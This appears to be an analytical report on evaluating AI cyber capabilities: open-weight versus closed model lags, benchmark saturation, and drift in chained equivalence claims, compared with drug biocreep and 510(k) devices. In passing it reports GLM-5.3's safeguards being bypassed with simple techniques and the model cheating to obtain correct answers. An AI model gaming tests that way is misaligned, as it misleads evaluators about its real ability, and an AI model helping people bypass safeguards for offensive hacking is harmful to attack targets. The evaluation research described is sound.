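| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Earlier closed frontier | 6 to 7 months | Cyber index |

The table is not good evidence that the gap widened between July and October, because the estimates cover different models. AISI's results also show that the lag for a single model can differ by almost three months between short tasks and long attacks. The statistical uncertainty is large too. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend on Epoch's cyber index, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months, so a difference of a month or two between two lags could easily be noise.

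The estimates are also less independent than they look. Epoch AI's index includes AISI's short tasks and ranges, and it counts the four difficulty levels of the short tasks as four separate benchmarks. CAISI and Epoch AI both use ExploitBench, Cybench and CVE-Bench.

None of these groups set an equivalence margin, so "similar" means only that the scores were close. There is much stronger evidence that GLM-5.2 is weaker than newer closed models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. On a set of hacking challenges, they scored 39.3% and 48.4%. Based on CAISI's standard errors, the 90% intervals for the difference (GLM-5.2 minus Opus 4.8) are about −19 to −14 points on ExploitBench and −16 to −2 points on the hacking challenges. Both intervals are entirely below zero, so GLM-5.2 is no more capable than Opus 4.8 on these tests, even with a margin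 of zero.

### A tie on one test and a gap on another

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, launched in August, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, had scored 83.8%, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, enough for a precise comparison. Treating the scores as independent samples gives a 90% interval for the difference of about −1.5 to 2.9 points, so the two models would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points in either direction.

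CyberGym can no longer separate strong models. Epoch AI considers it essentially saturated, because about 5% of the flaw descriptions are too vague to act on and the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. Anthropic found that frontier models could crash the software more than 95% of the time when any flaw counted. Defects in the test therefore account for many of the points models lose, and two models of quite different skill could both score about 84%.

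ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit, and top scores are still well below the maximum. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% at launch. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.80 out of 16 milestones, or 67.5%. If both companies scored the test the same way, the two models, which tied on CyberGym, were 13 percentage points apart on ExploitBench.

GLM-5.3 was much closer to the older Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own. They also used simple techniques that failed against Claude models to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had predicted that these abilities would spread, so it isn't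 a neutral judge, but the post also quotes CAISI's separate finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 multi-stage scenarios. The model completed three of them (23%) at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, but it still trailed the leaders. That 23% isn't comparable to the 29.2% that Mythos Preview scored on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which measures the share of all runs that succeed. A scenario completed once in many attempts would add very little to that share. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular also found GLM-5.3 had cheated to get some of its correct answers.

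An average score can hide both the limits of a model's ability and its best performance, as Kimi K3's results show. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Yet K3 never reached the highest milestone, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, a cyber range with a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. An evaluator who wanted to show that K3 couldn't take over such a network would have to explain that run, despite the lower average. The range has no active defenders, so one success there doesn't show that K3 could successfully attack a well-protected company.

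K3's overall cyber rating has a wider confidence interval than other models' because it is based only on ExploitBench. The Rasch model can place K3 on the same scale as models tested on several benchmarks, but only by assuming that K3's skill at developing exploits represents its other cyber skills. Results can also differ between reports on the same benchmark. Earlier that month, CAISI had reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2, almost 3 points below the later figure.

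### Could small models have found the same flaws?

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, sceptics said the company had exaggerated what was new about it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun called the reaction "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. Epoch AI reports some supporting evidence from the security startup AISLE, which claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

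The usual reply is that recognising a flaw in code someone has already singled out is much easier than finding it unaided. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one is flawed. Two models each spot the flaw 90% of the time when shown that function, but the first also wrongly flags 5% of sound functions, and the second 0.1%. On a test made only of flawed functions, they score the same. When searching the whole program, the first produces about 500 false alarms that someone has to check, and the second about ten.

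AISLE's result is therefore evidence that small models have one of the skills needed, and it counts against the idea that only Mythos Preview could understand such flaws. But it can't show that a small model is equivalent at finding them. A fairer test would include plenty of sound code, report false alarms, and account for cost, since a cheap model that searches many files in parallel might be good value despite its mistakes.

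Finding a flaw is also different from exploiting it. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation, 7 months ahead of the trend, compared with 3 months for GPT-5.5 (90% interval 1 to 5). It found no benchmark for discovery that could still separate the best models, and the evidence from real software is hard to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might also have found many of them.

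The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, ran something closer to a comparison, because other AI tools had already scanned their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. However, the result is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview and the earlier tools are equivalent, because even a much better model would have found almost nothing if few flaws were left.

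Some of the argument arose because people used the name Mythos Preview for different versions of the model. Some evaluators had tested an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The version that Anthropic gave to defenders in April was much stronger. Other people compared Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on benchmarks where both scored near the maximum.

A claim that a smaller model is equivalent to Mythos Preview in discovering flaws could be supported by an experiment that gives both models the same unfamiliar code with no hints and spends the same amount on each. Experts who don't know which model produced each report would then count the real flaws and the false alarms. The comparisons so far used other designs, which could support only parts of that claim.

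### Can better agent software close the gap?

In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen, a US consulting firm with a large cybersecurity business, had 18 American and Chinese models attack a company-style network on their own. Each model's overall score is the average of two scores, one for finding flaws in software and one for how far it got into the network. Claude Mythos scored 74 for finding flaws and 86 for getting into the network, for an overall score of 80, and was the only model to complete the whole attack. A later addendum adds newer models and revises some rankings.

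*最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (CBINEWS, 2026), an article on a Chinese trade site, gives other scores from the index: 49 for Grok-4.5, 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 for Claude Sonnet. Sonnet performed comparably to Mythos when Booz Allen ran it with an attack harness, a scaffold built for hacking. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes the harness as cheap.

This finding comes from a consultancy's own test, and the report uses it to argue for more spending on the kind of AI defence that such firms sell. Even if the result is accurate, it compares Sonnet plus a harness with Mythos. That is the right comparison for judging what a criminal could do with Sonnet, but showing that the two models are equivalent would require giving Mythos the same harness and seeing whether it pulled ahead again.

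Independent evidence supports the direction of the claim but not its size. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that open-weight models trailed Claude Opus on harder software and that a good harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout the tests. Because it has the same base model as GLM-5, Iozzo credits the later training. These tests cover finding bugs, not complete attacks, and open-weight models trail Opus by less than they trail Mythos.

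Token budgets can matter just as much. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a time horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, which rose to 10.5 hours when its failed tasks were rerun with 10 million tokens. By the study's estimate, horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the increase equals about ten months of progress, more than GLM-5's lag. Some of the gain may be luck, because retrying only the failed tasks can't lower a score. Even so, giving one model the larger budget could easily reverse the models' ranking.

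On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimates $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at its developer's prices. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated their ability.

### What "months behind" measures

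A lag turns a gap in capability into a length of time. If an open-weight model appears at time T with score C, and the best closed model first reached that score at time t, the lag is T − t. When the frontier rises at a steady v points a month and is now at F, this is

lag = (F − C) / v

The same gap in scores amounts to fewer months when the frontier is moving faster. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models were an average of 8 points, or four months, behind the frontier on its general index. It notes that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also roughly 8 points apart, and OpenAI took about eight months to make that improvement.

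Faster progress could account for much of the apparent narrowing in AISI's figures. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. A model that can handle tasks half as long as the frontier model's is 8 months behind at the first rate and 4.7 months behind at the second. Scaling the earlier lag of 6 to 10 months by the same ratio gives about 3.5 to 6 months, without any improvement in open-weight models relative to the frontier. This is only a rough check, because part of the change in doubling time may reflect a better estimate of the same period, and AISI didn't calculate its lags from task lengths. Still, a shorter lag alone doesn't show that open-weight models are catching up in ability.

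A lag measured in months doesn't immediately reflect a sudden jump at the frontier. If an open-weight model released on 6 April 2026 had exactly matched Opus 4.6, then two months old, its lag would have been two months. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview the next day, the gap in capability would have grown enormously, but the lag would have stayed the same. It would have grown only as months passed without an open-weight model that could match Mythos Preview. AISI accordingly warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

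Analysts also define the lag in different ways. *How far behind are open models?* counts all the ground that a new open-weight model makes up, so Kimi K2.5 contributes a gap of about ten months on one benchmark even though the model itself was not that far behind. In the same analysis, which covers general abilities, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The lag may be smaller on public benchmarks because developers tuned their models to them or because the questions leaked.

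The date from which a lag is counted back also matters. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's launch in mid-August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. Counting back from October, when Epoch AI published its estimate, gives March or April, a period that includes the announcement of Mythos Preview. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives general lags to the day, with Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December, but lags counted in days still depend on these choices.

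Months are still a useful unit for defenders, who want to know how long they have before anyone can download a model with today's best attack skills. What happens then depends on how they use the time. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the capability threshold set by Mythos Preview without causing a catastrophe, so releasing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have been more or less fine. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by this but was more nervous about it. His conclusion doesn't follow even if the two models are equally capable, because defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had spent months looking for flaws by the time GLM-5.3 arrived. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders had found more than 10,000. Many of those flaws would still have been unknown if the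 weights had been released in April.

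## Can equivalence be passed from one model to the next?

A developer who frequently releases models will usually want to compare each new one with the last. But the developer may have skipped a full evaluation of the last model because it was close to the one before. The case for the newest model then rests on a chain of comparisons in which only the first model has had a full evaluation.

In mathematics, an equivalence relation has to be transitive: if A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C, then A is equivalent to C. "Within 3 points of" isn't transitive. Suppose evaluators fully tested a reference model that scored 40, the danger threshold is 50 and the margin is 3 points. The next five releases score 43, 46, 49, 52 and 55. Each one passes as no more capable than the release before it, yet the fifth is 15 points above the reference and the fourth is already over the threshold.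 After k releases, the comparisons guarantee only that

C_k ≤ R + km

where R is the reference's score, m is the margin and C_k is the score of release k. The reference's clean result therefore covers release k only if R + km is below the threshold. In this example, it covers three releases.

A chain of at-least-as-capable claims can lead to errors in the other direction. A developer could end up applying the reference's safeguards to a model 15 points weaker, which is wasteful but not dangerous.

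A strict statistical test slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If the upper end of the 90% confidence interval has to be below the 3-point margin, a release that is truly 3 points better has only a 5% chance of passing. But if each release is truly 2 points better than the one before and the standard error is 0.3 points, each has about a 95% chance of passing, and all five pass about 79% of the time. The fifth model is then 10 points above the reference, which is the threshold. Adding questions makes this more likely, because a smaller standard error raises the chance that a release with a true gain just below the margin will pass.

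### Drift and random error

Errors in linking one test to the next also build up along a chain, but more slowly. If five links each have an independent standard error of 0.1 units of ability, the standard error of the whole chain is

√(5 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.22

The total is less than 0.5 because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, whereas drift adds up in full. In the Rasch model, with questions of equal difficulty, going from 40% to 55% is a gain of about 0.6 units, nearly three times the random error. More anchor items would shrink the random error but not the drift, because the gains are real.

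Linking errors can behave like drift if they aren't independent. If the same faulty anchor stays in every version of a test, all five errors may have the same sign, and the standard error could approach 0.5.

Capability is likely to drift upward because developers mostly release new versions when they are better. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, beat its reference model on all ten general benchmarks that Google listed for both. Smaller models in the same family are an exception, since customers may accept a weaker model that costs less. The risk is therefore greatest in a series of updates to one product, where it is also most tempting to compare each model with the last.

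### Biocreep in drug trials

Drug regulators have the same problem in reverse, with effectiveness drifting down instead of capability drifting up. When an effective drug already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so companies often run a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new drug isn't worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. If a slightly worse drug passes and becomes the comparator for the next trial, and this keeps happening, an approved drug can end up working no better than a placebo. *Non-inferiority trials* (D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan, 2003) calls this "biocreep" and considers it easy to prevent by always using the best drug as the comparator.

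AI developers can't copy that remedy directly. If a developer claims that a new model is no more capable than an earlier one, the most capable earlier model is the easiest comparison to pass. Using it is safe only if evaluators have tested that earlier model in full and found that it falls far enough below the threshold.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated how often biocreep would occur. Each series began with a placebo-controlled trial of an effective drug, followed by ten non-inferiority trials in which a new drug had to keep at least half of the comparator's effect. They varied how good the new drugs were, the size of the trials and whether a drug's effect changed over time.

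| Conditions | Series that approved an ineffective drug, worst case |
|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6% |
| The drugs work for a shrinking share of patients | 16% |
| The same, and analysts ignore uncertainty about the comparator's effect | 48% |

So biocreep was fairly rare when effects stayed constant and the analysis was sound. But another simulation is closer to AI development. When new drugs were on average slightly weaker than the current standard, an ineffective drug was approved in 23% of series, even with the correct analysis. When the new drugs' average stayed at a fixed level instead, this never happened. Both results assume that the share of patients who respond shrinks over time. AI developers also start from their latest model, but they try to improve on it.

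Series in which an ineffective drug was later approved tended to begin with a trial that had overestimated the first drug's effect more than usual. The AI counterpart is a first evaluation that underestimates the reference model's capabilities, so evaluators should put the most effort into elicitation in that first evaluation.

Anything that hides differences between treatments also makes biocreep more likely. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. Refusals and saturated benchmarks can similarly hide differences between AI models.

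In the drug system's defence, regulators rarely let long chains form. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), a review by the US Congress's audit office, covers applications for new drugs from 2002 to 2009. The FDA approved 18 of them on the basis of non-inferiority trials. FDA officials told GAO that later trials would most likely keep the original comparator unless the newer drug proved superior. The FDA had also noted that one newly approved drug would be unsuitable as a future comparator. However, some comparators had themselves been approved by comparison with another drug, so the protection wasn't complete.

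Trial results also suggest that biocreep isn't common. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, found final results for 63 registered trials, in which the new treatments did better than the old ones on average. They concluded that a general decline wasn't imminent. The same finding would be worrying for AI, because an average gain in capability moves a chain of models towards the danger threshold.

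The margins may offer little protection. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) applied the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials to simulated treatments, 69% of which were truly worse than the standard. In the median trial, a treatment that passed still had a 56% chance of being worse, though perhaps only slightly.

The FDA has become stricter about non-inferiority trials. In 2007 and 2008, it warned that they might not be able to show that drugs work for several mild infections that often clear up without treatment. Its 2010 draft guidance advised companies to justify their margins scientifically, and it issued the final version, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, in 2016. But tighter margins require larger trials. In an example from D'Agostino and colleagues, reducing the margin from 15 to 10 percentage points raises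 the number of patients needed from about 400 to about 900.

### Medical devices and their predicates

Chains of equivalence grew much longer in the US system for medical devices. Under a process known as 510(k), a company can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called a predicate. Congress created the process in 1976 and meant it as a stopgap, according to the Institute of Medicine. A 1990 law then let companies use newer devices as predicates, not only those already on sale in 1976.

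The first devices in these chains were sold before 1976, and the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) found that nobody had systematically assessed whether individual devices from that period were safe and effective. Finding a new device equivalent to one of them therefore didn't show that the new device was safe. New technology rarely prevented a finding of equivalence either. Of the submissions decided from 2005 to 2007 that involved new technological characteristics, the FDA found about 99.5% substantially equivalent.

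Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced one implant, the ASR, back through 95 devices. The ancestry branches because a company can claim equivalence to several earlier devices, called predicates, or to parts of them. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes their conclusion that the ASR "was never shown to be safe and effective". Surgeons had to replace it unusually often, a problem that showed up in Australia's joint registry after nine months and then got much worse. Ardaugh and colleagues also note that some predicates are no longer used because they performed poorly in patients.

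One notorious implant doesn't prove the whole system fails. The Institute of Medicine saw no public-health crisis from unsafe devices and thought the long use of older devices gave some confidence in them. Pilot argues in *Stifling Medical Device Innovation* that devices with full approval were more than 30 times as likely to be recalled as those cleared through 510(k), but the comparison isn't fair because full approval is mainly for the riskiest devices. The Institute of Medicine found the data on harm too poor to support confident conclusions either way.

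It did conclude that 510(k) couldn't become a real test of safety while companies only had to show equivalence to any previously cleared device, and it recommended replacing the process, which is still in use. The reforms have been narrower. The 1990 law let the FDA request clinical evidence when new technology might make a device less safe than its predicate. In May 2011, the agency ordered makers of metal-on-metal hip implants to study their products after sale, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) describes.

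The EU Code of Practice has a similar weakness because it allows some older AI models to be used as references without a full assessment. Its six-month rule does at least deal with references that turn out to be unsafe.

### Breaking the chain

The example with five releases shows how well different remedies would work for AI. The table again assumes that scores measure capability without error. "Skip" means the developer releases the model without a full evaluation.

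| Release | Score | Compare with previous release | Compare with last fully evaluated model | Total allowance of 6 points | Evaluate every third release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | skip | skip | skip | skip |
| 2 | 46 | skip | evaluate | skip | skip |
| 3 | 49 | skip | skip | evaluate | evaluate |
| 4 | 52 | skip | evaluate: over threshold | evaluate: over threshold | skip |
| 5 | 55 | skip | require safeguards | require safeguards | skip |

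**The developer can compare each release with the last fully evaluated model.** Release 2 is 6 points above the original reference, so it needs a full evaluation. It scores 46, which leaves room for a 3-point margin below the threshold, so it can become the new reference. Release 3 counts as equivalent to release 2, but release 4 doesn't. The developer therefore does two full evaluations and learns that release 4 is over the threshold before releasing it. Release 5 is at least as capable as release 4, so it needs safeguards too.

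This is the best default. Google's framework already requires it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash relies directly on 3.7 Flash, which was fully assessed. How often developers need to run a full evaluation depends on how fast models improve. If each release gained only 1 point, the first three could skip a full evaluation and the fourth would need one.

When the original reference is no longer available, evaluators can add up the gains measured at each step and require a full evaluation once the total exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 6 points, releases 1 and 2 pass, but release 3 needs a full evaluation. Release 3 scores 49, so the limit for the next chain has to be less than 1 point, and release 4 needs a full evaluation too.

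The allowance also has to cover measurement error. Suppose each release gains 2 points and each comparison has an independent standard error of 0.5. After three releases, the measured total is exactly 6, but its standard error is about 0.87 and the upper end of the 90% interval is 7.4, so release 3 needs a full evaluation. If each comparison uses fresh questions, a chain of five needs five times as many questions per comparison to be as precise as one direct comparison with the original reference, which is another reason to keep old models available.

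Evaluators could instead divide the allowance in advance. Splitting 6 points evenly over five releases gives each a margin of 1.2 points, which Release 1 would fail. Testing against that margin takes about six times as many questions as testing against a 3-point margin.

**Developers should run a full evaluation at set intervals.** A rule based only on the number of releases can fail even when the developer follows it. In the last column of the table, release 3 passes with a score of 49, the count restarts, and releases 4 and 5 go out above the threshold. After each evaluation, the developer also has to check that the new reference's score plus the gains allowed before the next evaluation stays below the threshold.

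Time limits have the same weakness. If the developer releases a model every month, none of the five releases needs a full evaluation under a six-month limit. If it releases one every three months, releases 2 and 4 need full evaluations, and the developer finds the problem in time.

A limit on gain works better, provided that evaluators measure the gain from the last full evaluation. If a gain of 6 points triggers a new evaluation, releases 2 and 4 each need one. If evaluators measure only the gain over the previous release, they never see more than 3 points. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) addresses a related problem, how to measure whether AI progress is speeding up. It proposes measuring the rate of improvement from a model at least three months older when releases are frequent. With monthly releases, evaluators in this example would see a gain of 9 points instead of 3. But a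 three-month comparison would still miss slow drift, because a product that gained 3 points every three months would never show a gain of more than 3.

A time limit is still useful as a backstop, because better elicitation can reveal dangerous capabilities that an earlier evaluation missed, even if the models haven't changed. But the limit needs to be a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer only 10% for evaluation frequency, partly because its framework ties the schedule to an undefined "safety buffer".

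Developers can also change the limits gradually. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes to commitments weakened or removed them. The companies' own accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. A developer could, for example, raise the total allowance from 6 points to 9 and then to 12 as its models drift. The record of the original full evaluation should therefore include the allowance, and the developer should have to do another full evaluation before increasing it.
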